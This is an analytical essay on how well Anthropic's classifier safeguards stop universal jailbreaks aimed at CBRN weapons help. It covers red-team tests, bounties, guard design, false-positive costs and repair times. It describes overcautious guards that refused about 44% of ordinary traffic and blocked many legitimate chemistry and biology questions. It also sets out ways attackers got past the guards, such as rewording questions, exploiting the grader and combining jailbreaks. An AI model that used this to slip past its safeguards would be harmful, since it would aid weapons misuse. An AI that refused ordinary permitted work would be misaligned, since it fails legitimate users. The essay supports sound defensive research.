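The participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was protected by prototype safeguards. They had ten questions about CBRN weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of them their jailbreak got the model to answer. A language model graded each answer against a checklist of details that often appeared in answers from a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for the model without safeguards.

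Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The test is usually described as "over 3,000 hours" based on this estimate. The researchers calibrated it with participants' own reports of their time and warn that it could be too high.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even with half the detail of the unguarded model's answers. One seemed to, but the researchers found that a software error had let participants see a little more text after the guards flagged an answer. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no report answered more than five questions. A real attacker can combine several jailbreaks, so the researchers also pooled each participant's reports, and the best participant then reached six.

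Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. Nine reports passed more than six of the ten questions at half detail. Under the looser definition, which requires only a majority of questions, those nine jailbreaks were universal, though probably not highly effective. Sharma and colleagues required either all ten questions or full detail on most of them, so they could say that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

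The half-detail scores may also overstate the attackers' success. The researchers judged that the strongest reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the safeguards. Some answers scored points for their length, and others answered a more harmless question than the one asked. A passing answer could therefore provide much less than half the help of a fully detailed one. But participants earned their money at half detail, so the test doesn't show how much they could have extracted with a financial reason to go further.

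Success also varied widely between questions, with only four reports passing the most resistant question and more than thirty passing the easiest. Such correlated failures make retries less useful, and they mean the difficulty of a real project would depend heavily on which questions it raised. Sharma and colleagues recommend testing with questions that real attackers would need answered.

The prototype was also far stricter than any guard Anthropic could have deployed, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

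### From ten questions to fifty steps

Sharma and colleagues used the best participant's results to illustrate how the guards might affect a longer project. They assumed that a step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. Because the best participant got full detail on six of ten questions, they assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting full detail at each step and a 40% chance of getting half.

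The average chance of success at each step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%, compared with 95% for someone with an unguarded model. Using these averages, the chance of completing all fifty steps is about 8% without the guards and about two in a million with them, a reduction by a factor of roughly 36,000. The researchers drew random samples from the model and report a median reduction by a factor of about 100,000.

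The paper stresses that the model is only an illustration and lists its weaknesses. Real steps depend on one another and differ in difficulty, and a non-expert can recover from some errors by asking again. Retries greatly change the result. If both people get a second attempt at every step, with the other assumptions unchanged, the chance of success per step rises to about 94.7% with the guards and 99.75% without them. Over fifty steps, these become about 7% and 88%, so the guards now reduce the chance of success by a factor of only about 13.

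A 13-fold reduction would still be valuable, but it is far smaller than five orders of magnitude, and the only change was allowing one retry per step. The larger reduction is more plausible if failures are hard to recognise or steps are expensive to repeat, as is often the case in laboratory work.

### The public challenge

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic ran a public test with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the safeguards on the first question, four got past them on all eight. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and averaged 50 hours.

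According to Anthropic's online post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares its title with the research paper, participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge in total. No one succeeded in the first five days, and four participants succeeded in the last two. Anthropic judged that only one of them used a universal jailbreak. It considered another borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and rework the approach for some others. The other two passed with several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. In a later summary of its early testing, Anthropic counts one universal jailbreak.

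All four people got answers to every question, so whether they used one jailbreak or several made little difference to what they learned. It matters more to everyone else, because someone who finds a single strategy can post it online for novices to copy. A collection of tricks, each fitted to its own question, is less useful to someone with different questions.

Even the successful attackers had to keep working to get from one question to the next. They needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader on the sixth question, and after answering seven, they needed at least three more hours of active work for the eighth. If every new question took three hours, thirty questions would take ninety hours, which is a lot of work but possible for someone with months available. The true total could be lower, because the eighth question may have been unusually hard, or much higher for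 a novice.

Participants in the challenge could also learn at once from a grader whether an answer contained enough correct detail, while a novice carrying out a real attack would have to follow the instructions and see what happened. Anthropic left the safeguards unchanged all week, although in practice it would try to repair them. Both differences made the challenge easier than a real attack, but participants had only a week and little experience with safeguards of this kind.

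### What the answers were worth

Anthropic also compared the detail in the successful answers with the detail an unguarded model would have given. Answers earned one point for each useful detail on the question's checklist.

| Question | Average of passing jailbreak answers | Pass mark | Average of unguarded answers | Jailbreak average as a share of unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.8 | 62% |
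| 2 | 4.8 | 4 | 4.4 | 109% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 6.2 | 6 | 8.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 5 | 8.6 | 59% |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4 | 9.6 | 63% |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 5.0 | 5 | 7.2 | 69% |

On seven of the eight questions, the jailbreak answers contained between 59% and 75% of the detail in the unguarded ones. Anthropic says this gap is probably due in large part to people moving on as soon as they passed. The scores fit that explanation, since the jailbreak average is within 0.2 points of the pass mark on six questions. They are therefore better evidence of where Anthropic set the pass mark than of the most that a jailbreak could extract.

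On question 2, the jailbreak average was higher than the unguarded average, but this doesn't mean that the jailbreak improved the model. The jailbreak average includes only answers that passed, so it could not fall below 4, while the unguarded average also includes weak answers. The pass mark on this question was also unusually close to the unguarded average, at 91% of it, compared with 42% on question 6.

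A checklist can't show which details matter most. An answer with two-thirds of the points might be missing only minor refinements, or the one detail the procedure can't work without.

### Getting past the guards and still losing

Better evidence that jailbreaks damage answers comes from the earlier two-month test. Sharma and colleagues gave a sample of the participants' prompts to a model with no safeguards, and only about 16% produced a passing answer. The researchers think participants had changed the meaning of their questions so much to evade the guards that they were no longer asking for the required information. With refusal training alone, the success rate was about 14%, and with guards on both inputs and outputs it was 0.5%.

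Some jailbreaks reduce a model's ability more than others. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by testing Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, 49% with one jailbreak, and 32.3% with another, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers warn that this difference suggests attackers could find new methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

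Anthropic also tested whether a working jailbreak helps a novice. It recruited 24 people who had technical or scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology and asked them to spend up to 16 hours writing a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight also had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert red-teamer's jailbreak for them. Graders with extensive biosecurity experience scored the plans against a checklist.

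The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both of the others. The people with the jailbreak did not differ statistically significantly from those with only the internet. Anthropic had confirmed that the jailbreak tool could get virology answers out of the model despite its safeguards, but the answers didn't seem to help.

This is the most direct support for including quality in the definition, but it comes from a very small trial. Groups of eight were large enough to reveal the large benefit of an unguarded model, but could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbroken one. The group using the jailbroken model also had trouble reaching the models and the tool at first, so Anthropic gave it a third day while the others had two. The lost time may have lowered its scores, and the extra day may have raised them. The trial tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic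 warns against assuming that all jailbreaks degrade a model's answers as much. Given the spread that Cunningham and colleagues found, another jailbreak might well have helped participants.

### Testing the guards that people would actually use

The red-teamers in the two early tests did not face the guards that Anthropic deployed with Opus 4. The deployed guards were smaller models meant to raise fewer false alarms, and Anthropic warned that they might therefore be easier to beat. Before release, it applied a range of known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions to produce 10,000 test examples. The near-final guards blocked either the prompt or the answer in 99.7% of them. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had earlier extracted at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The system that had withstood the two-month test blocked 93.1% of that set.

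These are high rates, but they measure performance against known attacks. Attackers can also retry. If each new variation had an independent 0.3% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 230 tries. In practice, failures probably cluster on particular methods and questions, so some attackers would do much better and others much worse. Before release, human red-teamers found several methods that extracted relevant information. Most of the answers were badly degraded, though Anthropic says this varied.

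Cunningham and colleagues later gave people eight CBRN questions and counted each attack that answered more than five of them at half detail. Participants found 13 such attacks in 695,000 prompts against guards of the older design, which Anthropic had tuned to refuse few legitimate requests. Four of these attacks were universal at half detail, meaning they answered all eight questions, and the people who found them reported an average of 27 hours' work.

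Testers found two such attacks in 226,000 prompts against a newer design, which judges each answer together with the question that produced it. One of the attacks took 100 hours of work and got answers to all eight questions at half the detail. At the older guards' rate, testers would have found about four attacks, so the difference could easily be luck. But they found five in 569,000 prompts against a version of the new design that uses less compute. That is about the same rate, which makes a real improvement more likely.

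No participant got the lower-compute version to answer all eight questions with detail similar to an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. So a bounty can miss jailbreaks that a more skilled or better equipped attacker would find.

The final system in the paper resisted attacks best. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. This 2026 claim is weaker than the result of the two-month test, in which nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail. An attack that answered every question with three-quarters of the detail would be consistent with it, and might be quite useful to a novice.

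### A standing reward

Since May 2025, Anthropic has also run a bug bounty on the guards. It gives approved participants eight harmful questions about biology and free access to a guarded model, and grades the answers automatically. More than 100 people a month have taken part on average.

The reward reflects both parts of the definition, since Anthropic pays more for a jailbreak that answers more of the questions and more for better answers. Participants can earn something from a partial success but still have a reason to look for a universal jailbreak. Because the reward increases by degree, the bounty doesn't need a cutoff for what counts as universal.

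In May 2025, bug bounty rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000. Anthropic calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak would earn $520 an hour. The February 2026 Risk Report gives a maximum of $45,000, or $900 an hour for the same work. A May 2026 version of the programme's page, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, listed a maximum of $35,000. Anthropic may have lowered the maximum, or one of the two documents may have been out of date.

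The bounty improves on a single test because people keep attacking the safeguards as both the safeguards and the attack methods change. But everyone works on the same eight questions, so a participant can adjust a jailbreak until it works on all eight without showing that it would work on a ninth. The public challenge suggests that it often wouldn't, at least without more work. Anthropic could test this more directly by holding back some questions and trying each successful jailbreak on them unchanged.

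A month with few or no reported jailbreaks is also hard to interpret. The safeguards may be strong, or people who find good jailbreaks may prefer to keep or sell them. Anthropic says it looks for signs that universal jailbreaks sell for more than it pays, because such a market would undermine the programme. Outsiders have little evidence for judging this, because participants sign an agreement not to reveal the questions. They also need Anthropic's permission to reveal any jailbreak they find, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

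## What the narrow target made possible to build

All of these tests used a short list of questions from one field. Anthropic could write such a list because it had already decided which few uses of its models worried it most. That decision also made the guards easier to build. A classifier guard has to distinguish forbidden content from everything else people ask about, and this is much easier when the forbidden content is help with a biological weapon than when it is anything that might hurt someone.

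### Writing the rules

To build the guards for Opus 4, Anthropic sorted uses of its models into three types: prohibited uses, uses that could be permissible but are relevant to its threat models, and clearly permissible uses. It calls the resulting rules a constitution. The second type is the hardest to handle, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask about the same organism. A guard trained only on weapons questions and clearly harmless ones might block every mention of a virus.

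Sharma and colleagues published the rules for an experimental guard against chemical weapons. The short prohibited list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, along with getting around the controls on their sale. The much longer permitted list includes ordinary chemistry, such as how batteries work, and requests unrelated to chemistry, such as writing a film review. It even includes counterfeiting money, insider trading and hacking into hospitals.

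Anthropic relies on other safeguards, including the model's own refusals, to deal with those crimes, so the guard is supposed to ignore them. Its training data therefore includes examples of serious wrongdoing labelled as outside its scope.

The permitted list also makes the guards more secure. Adding examples based on it improved robustness to attacks by over 40%. The researchers compared guards at a fixed rate of false positives, meaning legitimate requests wrongly blocked. A guard that flags ordinary chemistry as weapons chemistry has to be made less sensitive to stay within that rate, so it misses more attacks.

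### From rules to guards

Sharma and colleagues then had a helpful-only model, a version without refusals, write questions for every rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filtered out accidental refusals. Automated tools translated and paraphrased the examples and combined them with known jailbreak methods, so that the guards would also recognise disguised requests. Contractors supplied ordinary conversations. Because a model wrote the examples, Anthropic didn't need to collect real weapons conversations, and it could cover a new threat by adding a rule and generating more examples.

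The method depends on clean examples near the boundary. For some guards, the researchers also had a model invent new attacks, along with harmless questions for contrast. They left this material out of the chemical-weapons guards because the supposedly harmless questions were too similar to the forbidden ones.

The researchers trained two guards on the examples. The input guard reads the user's prompt. The output guard scores the answer after each token (a word or part of a word), estimating whether the finished answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer once a score passes a threshold. Only the highest score so far matters, because the system can't resume an answer after stopping it. So during training, the researchers gradually shifted from using each token's own score to using the highest score up to that point.

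A guard that works this way can act too late. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, but in 117 cases the text released before the block was already harmful.

Finally, the researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives, or harmless requests that get blocked, within set limits. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A narrower subject should allow more protection within the same limits, because fewer harmless requests resemble the forbidden ones.

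### What the guards cost in 2025

The chemical-weapons guards blocked more than 95% of attack attempts that used methods they had not been trained on, while the model's refusal training alone blocked 14%. The guards increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

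The guards also added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The average prompt in the researchers' sample was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600, so prompts made up about 97% of the text the guards processed.

Even with a narrow subject, the guards needed better training to keep false positives low. The prototype from the two-month test dealt only with CBRN weapons and still refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. When the researchers applied improved methods to the prototype's rules, the false-positive rate fell to about 1.74%. The same methods with rules for chemical weapons alone produced the 0.38-point increase. Better training therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and the narrower subject may account for some of the rest. The comparison is rough because 1.74% is a total rate and 0.38 points is an increase.

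The guards' mistakes mostly affect people who work in the blocked field. The guards wrongly blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26.05% of the much harder chemistry questions in GPQA. In 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. By these figures, someone discussing chemistry meets extra refusals about nine times as often as the average user. Larger guards made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, which suggests that the mistakes came partly from the smaller guards' limited knowledge of advanced chemistry.

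### The price of one percentage point

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and ten of them come from people seriously trying to build a weapon. A guard that catches 95% of dangerous conversations and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the others would stop nine or ten dangerous conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones.

Now suppose the company could catch 99% by raising the false positive rate by one percentage point. The guard would block another 100,000 harmless conversations a day and stop, on average, 0.4 more dangerous ones, or 250,000 harmless conversations blocked for each additional dangerous one stopped. Reviewers would have to read more than 10,000 harmless blocked conversations for each dangerous one, up from about 500.

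That could still be worthwhile if the extra conversation would otherwise lead to a pandemic. How much the company gains depends on how many answers the attacker needs. For someone who needs only one, the stricter threshold cuts the chance of getting it from 5% to 1%. Someone who needs dozens already has little chance against the 95% guard without a method that reliably beats it, and a slightly stricter threshold may not stop such a method. A company trying to stop every harmful answer therefore has a much stronger reason to adopt the stricter threshold than one trying to stop long projects.

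The average rate also doesn't show which users are blocked. Suppose 2% of the conversations, or 200,000 a day, are about biology, and that all the false positives fall on them. At the original rate, the guard would wrongly block 2.5% of biology conversations. If the overall rate rose by one percentage point, it would wrongly block 52.5% of them, and biologists would have little use for the model.

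### Cheaper guards in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues later reduced the computing cost by giving most conversations only a very cheap check. They compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for inputs and outputs | 100 | 0.073% |
| One guard that reads each answer with its question | 150 | 0.038% |
| A small guard that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
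| A probe that passes suspicious cases to a larger guard | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe is a simple formula that turns the numbers the main model computes as it writes into a harmfulness score. It adds almost no computation because the model has already produced those numbers. For one openly available model, the researchers calculated that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate guard model.

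Using the probe instead of the small guard as the first check cuts the average compute per conversation to roughly an eighth. If the larger guard uses one unit of compute per conversation, the first check uses c, and a fraction f of traffic goes on to the larger guard, the average is c + f. The small guard used about a third of a unit and passed on about 10% of traffic, for a total of about 0.43. The probe uses close to zero and passed on about 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055.

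This works only if the first check can clear nearly all traffic, and a narrow subject makes that easier. A system that checked for every kind of harm would probably have to send many more conversations to the larger guard.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, ending on January 1, 2026, while the guards ran in the background. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. That comparison makes the improvement look larger than it was, because their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of live traffic. Two of the other designs they tried refused less than the final one. They also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate guards did.

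The compute savings are much more impressive. If the older guards added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model, guards that use 3.5% as much would add less than 1%.

### What the guards blocked before release

The near-final Opus 4 guards blocked everything from Anthropic's internal planning trial, but only 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test and 64.6% of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). WMDP's creators designed its questions to stand in for hazardous knowledge without revealing it, so the last figure doesn't mean that the guards let through a third of dangerous questions. A guard that blocked every question in these two sets would block a good deal of general biology that students and medical researchers need, and someone worried about false positives could reasonably complain that 64.6% is too high.

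In a separate test, Anthropic's guards wrongly blocked 17.9% of advanced biology questions from GPQA. That figure rose to 21.5% after Anthropic retrained the guards on new attacks, so strengthening the protection again blocked more legitimate questions.

The perfect score on the internal trial offers limited reassurance, because people working with an unguarded model have no reason to disguise their questions. The attacks from the earlier bounty are a harder test. The new guards blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the earlier system, so about a quarter as many attacks got through.

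### A pass mark for testers

A narrow subject also lets testers define success, because eight or ten questions can reasonably represent that subject, while no short list could represent every harmful request on every subject. And if the promise were to stop every harmful answer, even one minor failure would break it, so the test would show little about whether the safeguards were improving.

OpenAI measures its progress in a similar way. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company used automated tools to search for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack's success rate was 10.0%, and it fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened them. Engineers can use these figures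 to judge how dangerous a particular attack is and whether a repair worked, but not to rule out a different attack.

### Who has a reason to break the guards

Anthropic also expects the incentive to discover jailbreaks to be "somewhat limited" because the ASL-3 guards cover a small number of uses. A system that refused many popular requests would give many people a reason to look for a way around it, and some of them would post what they found. Legitimate users whose work the guards would block can apply for an exemption, which should give them less reason to attack the system.

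If this is right, the narrow scope makes public universal jailbreaks rarer because fewer skilled people look for them. A broader guard might block more dangerous content and still be less secure if it attracted many more attackers.

The argument is plausible, but Anthropic offers no measurements to support it. People also break safeguards for money, status or amusement, as the hundreds who got past the first question in the public challenge showed. Some ordinary users still have a practical motive, because the experimental guards wrongly blocked about a quarter of advanced chemistry questions and their rules also covered attempts to disguise a conversation on any topic. Exemptions help researchers at established organisations more than students working alone.

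The argument also weakens as the range of blocked topics grows. Claude Fable 5's biology block is much wider, so it affects more people with legitimate reasons to want a way around it.

### Other ways to limit misuse

Anthropic could have relied on other methods, and it uses some of them alongside the guards. They differ in how much they cover and who bears the cost:

| Method | Coverage | Main cost | Main weakness |
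|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Potentially every harmful subject | Refusals of harmless requests | One jailbreak can unlock many subjects |
| Narrow classifier guards | Selected weapons uses | False positives in one field and extra computing | Nothing outside the chosen uses |
| Monitoring a field and acting against accounts | Single answers and patterns of behaviour | Reviewing conversations and restricting some legitimate users | Attackers can open new accounts |
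| Removing knowledge from training data | Everyone who uses the model, including someone who steals it | Legitimate users lose the knowledge too | Hard to update or make exceptions |

**Refusal training** applies most widely and needs no second model. Its weakness is that the same model has to be helpful and recognise when someone is manipulating it. Sharma and colleagues trained a model to refuse successful attacks, but the training did not generalise reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

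Refusal training has improved since then, as OpenAI's scores on its own difficult biology prompts show. These are results for the models alone, without separate monitors:

| Model | Safe on severe requests | Safe on dual-use requests | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

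From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave up a little safety and greatly reduced unnecessary refusals. The newest scores, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), are better than GPT-5.4's in every column, so developers can sometimes improve safety and usefulness together. But GPT-6 Astra refused 2.2% of harmless requests, twice GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.1%.

A model's refusals can also get worse from one version to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused requests for help evading screening when its separate biology classifiers were switched off. Earlier models tested the same way had refused much more often. Every variant with the full safeguards refused these requests. OpenAI corrected the model after SecureBio reported the problem, but without a second layer of safeguards, it could have reached users.

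**OpenAI's monitoring** starts from a wider subject than Anthropic's original guards. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 system first used a fast model to decide whether a conversation was about biology, while the first stage of their own system looks for jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's 2026 models keep the two-stage structure, in which a second model examines the conversations that the first one flags and decides whether to block the answer. The second model also blocks some help with dual-use laboratory work, such as troubleshooting certain virus experiments, unless the user belongs to a vetted organisation.

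OpenAI also tracks each account's behavior over time. An account that repeatedly sets off the monitors may face automated and then human review, and OpenAI can restrict its access or ban it. This suits threats that involve a long project, because a person who asks for dozens of dangerous answers leaves a pattern even if some requests get through. But OpenAI acknowledges that acting against accounts is a "coarse tool" when the same knowledge has good and bad uses. A mistaken ban also harms a scientist far more than one blocked answer does.

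On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the GPT-5.6 monitors caught 87.7% of the biology cases at the prompt, 89.7% at the answer, and 94.8% overall. If the two checks failed independently and either could catch any case, together they would catch about 98.7%. The lower actual figure suggests that they tend to miss the same cases, so adding another layer helps less than multiplying the failure rates would imply. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to make such shared failures less likely.

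SecureBio's outside tests show that wider coverage can lead to more refusals of harmless requests. GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Over the same period, the share of harmless requests wrongly refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best models on this test refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts by combining their own refusals with separate safeguards.

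OpenAI's experience with hacking gives some support to the idea that a narrow subject is easier to guard. The company uses the same monitor design for biology and cybersecurity, but the GPT-5.6 monitors caught only 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of tests reported in the system card, often within hours. Dangerous hacking resembles the everyday work of programmers and security staff, so it is hard to forbid one without restricting the other. The comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI used different test cases for the two fields and the institute had inside information about the safeguards.

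Developers can **remove dangerous knowledge** from the model itself by filtering it out of the training data or trying to make a finished model unlearn it. In principle, this could protect against jailbreaks and theft, because a model can't easily reveal what it doesn't know. But Sharma and colleagues note that unlearning often fails to erase the knowledge completely, and that filtering is less flexible than a guard. A company can retrain a guard when its view of the threat changes, or switch it off for a vetted laboratory. With filtered training data, it may have to train another model to make either change. Filtering also doesn't block information that a user supplies or the model finds online.

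### Did feasibility set the target?

A sceptic could say that Anthropic chose a threat it already knew how to defend against, and the timing gives this some support. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues described defending against universal jailbreaks while keeping a model practical to deploy as "tractable". Four months later, Anthropic interpreted its deployment standard as focused on such jailbreaks and set aside other routes to harm, some of them "far harder to guard against".

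Anthropic also had a strong interest in how the standard was interpreted. The 2025 policy made deployment depend on meeting the standard, and no known safeguard could stop every harmful answer. An interpretation that required this would have kept Opus 4 off the market.

Anthropic replies that it made the commitment while easy, public universal jailbreaks were still the clearest route to catastrophe, and that closing this route was a "challenging technical problem". The early results support calling it challenging, since the first guards to withstand months of attack refused too much ordinary traffic to be usable. A high refusal rate on plainly worded questions would have been an easier target.

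The reply gives a convincing reason to start with public universal jailbreaks. An attacker who can copy a working jailbreak from a website doesn't need a harder method, so blocking the harder methods first would have achieved little. It is less convincing as a reason to stop there, because once public universal jailbreaks become rare, most of the remaining risk lies on other routes, and one of those becomes the clearest route for an attacker.

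OpenAI takes a similar position in its GPT-5.6 card, where it says it is "less concerned" about one response getting past one layer of safeguards because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help. This agreement is some evidence that Anthropic's focus reflects the actual threat. But OpenAI faces the same commercial pressure to choose a standard it can meet, and SecureBio, which helped Anthropic develop its threat models, also tests OpenAI's models.

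Anthropic widened the scope of its safeguards with Fable 5, after its researchers had cut the computing they required to a small fraction of the earlier level. This is consistent with computing demands having helped to set the original scope. However, Anthropic's models had also become more capable in biology, which would justify a wider block even if the safeguards still required as much computing as before. Feasibility probably influenced how far the 2025 safeguards reached, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic began with universal jailbreaks, which it had no practical way to stop when it made the commitment.

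## Whether rare and quickly repaired jailbreaks are enough

Anthropic doesn't expect its safeguards to stop every universal jailbreak. It argues that such jailbreaks are hard to find, and that it will notice them and repair the safeguards before anyone can finish a project lasting weeks or months. Repairs can be slower if jailbreaks are very hard to find, and jailbreaks can be more frequent if repairs take only hours. Detection is harder to do without, because Anthropic can't repair a weakness it doesn't know about.

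In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic considered seven ways in which an attacker might get serious help from a model:

1. Use a universal jailbreak that anyone can find with a simple internet search.
2. Find a private universal jailbreak.
3. Get a private one from someone else, for example on the black market.
4. Exploit an exemption that Anthropic has given to a trusted user.
5. Steal the model's weights and run it without safeguards.
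6. Use a copy that someone else has stolen and made available.
7. Ask innocent-looking questions whose answers add up to dangerous help.

In February 2026 Anthropic added another route but redacted it. Anthropic considers a public jailbreak the most likely route. Its argument about time fits that route best, is weaker for private jailbreaks and exemptions, and hardly applies to stolen weights.

### One day in five or ten

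In May 2025 Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would generally be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". It also expected these jailbreaks to make the model's answers at least somewhat worse. If they were available far more often, Anthropic thought it would very likely notice and could then consider more burdensome remedies.

One day in ten is about 37 days a year, and one day in five is 73. Anthropic expects an attacker to need help for weeks or months, so a single gap of 37 or 73 days could cover much or all of a project. The same days would be far less useful to the attacker if they came one at a time throughout the year. The danger depends mostly on how long each gap lasts, but the forecast limits only the total number of days.

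Jailbreaks that work only occasionally could still help a patient attacker. Suppose a jailbreak works every tenth day and the attacker runs into a problem on a random day. They would wait four and a half days on average before they could use it. If they face thirty such problems and have to solve each one before reaching the next, the waits add about 135 days to the project. If the jailbreak works every fifth day, the average wait is two days and the total is 60. Someone prepared to spend a year on a weapon could accept either delay. In practice the delays would probably be longer, because Anthropic would repair each jailbreak and the attacker would have to find and learn a new one each time.

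Some attackers wouldn't need thirty answers. Someone stuck at a single bottleneck may need only one day with a working jailbreak, in which case repairing jailbreaks quickly offers little protection. Zvi Mowshowitz considers such an attacker plausible in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), his review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report.

The forecast fits very different patterns of gaps. If gaps don't overlap, the share of the year they cover is the number of gaps multiplied by their average length in days, divided by 365. The table shows four combinations of number and length that reach 10%. The last column gives the chance that no gap starts in a nine-month period, assuming gaps start at random and independently of one another.

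| Average length of a gap | Gaps per year | Chance of none in nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36.5 | Practically zero |
| 5 days | 7.3 | 0.4% |
| 10 days | 3.7 | 6% |
| 36.5 days | 1 | 47% |

When Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report, the guards had been in service for roughly nine months, and Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak during that period. This is good evidence that short gaps were not occurring often enough to add up to a tenth of the year, provided that Anthropic would have noticed them. That is a reasonable assumption, because public jailbreaks are easy to notice almost by definition.

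The same record is weak evidence against rare, long gaps, which are the pattern that would help a novice most. If a five-week gap occurred once a year on average, there would still be a nearly even chance of seeing none in nine months.

### How quickly Anthropic can repair the guards

How long a gap lasts depends partly on the repair it needs. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that it could often adjust its guards within 1 to 10 days if the overall system could stay the same. More sophisticated attacks might expose a fundamental weakness and require new defences, which could take weeks to months. A quick adjustment would interrupt a long project, but new defences might take as long as the project itself.

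For the quicker kind of repair, Anthropic has a language model write many variations of a reported jailbreak and then retrains the guards on them. To test this method, it took about 16,000 prompts from its two-month test with invited red-teamers and divided them by date into two halves. Before retraining, 11% of the attacks in the later half succeeded. After the guards trained on variations of the earlier attacks, 0.53% did.

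Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create the new guard and one to two hours to evaluate it, though deploying it could take days. The retrained guard also blocked legitimate questions about advanced biology more often. Anthropic thought it could probably fix this by adding harmless examples to the training data.

Dividing the prompts by date made the test more realistic, because a company has to learn from past attacks and then face new ones. But both halves came from the same exercise, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones more than a newcomer's attacks would.

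The average success rate is also a poor measure of how effective the best remaining attack is. If the later half contained about 8,000 prompts, about 42 of them still worked, and an attacker would need only one universal jailbreak among those. Anthropic acknowledges that some attacks will probably get around this kind of repair entirely.

In practice, repairs were slower than the test might suggest. By February 2026 Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks it had learned about from its bug bounty and outside red-teamers, but the repairs took longer than it "had hoped". The 2025 standard required Anthropic to fix breaches before they could meaningfully help an attacker. Anthropic did not publish the repair times, so outsiders can't judge whether it met that requirement.

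Some of the delay may have been deliberate. Anthropic considers how widely known a jailbreak is, how good the resulting answers are, what the repair would require and how it would affect legitimate users. It can reasonably treat a private report as less urgent than a method circulating online, since a bounty participant who reports a jailbreak is unlikely to be building a weapon. But someone else may have found the same weakness and kept quiet about it.

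Anthropic also generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before it deploys significantly changed guards. This reduces the chance that a repair introduces a new vulnerability, but it takes time.

Repairs may also protect against unreported attacks. In its early research, Anthropic found that training the guards against one type of jailbreak could help against types left out of the training. By February 2026 it had also noticed that many of the private jailbreaks exploited overlapping weaknesses. If that continues, each repair blocks more than one jailbreak, and new ones should become harder to find.

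### Noticing a jailbreak that nobody reports

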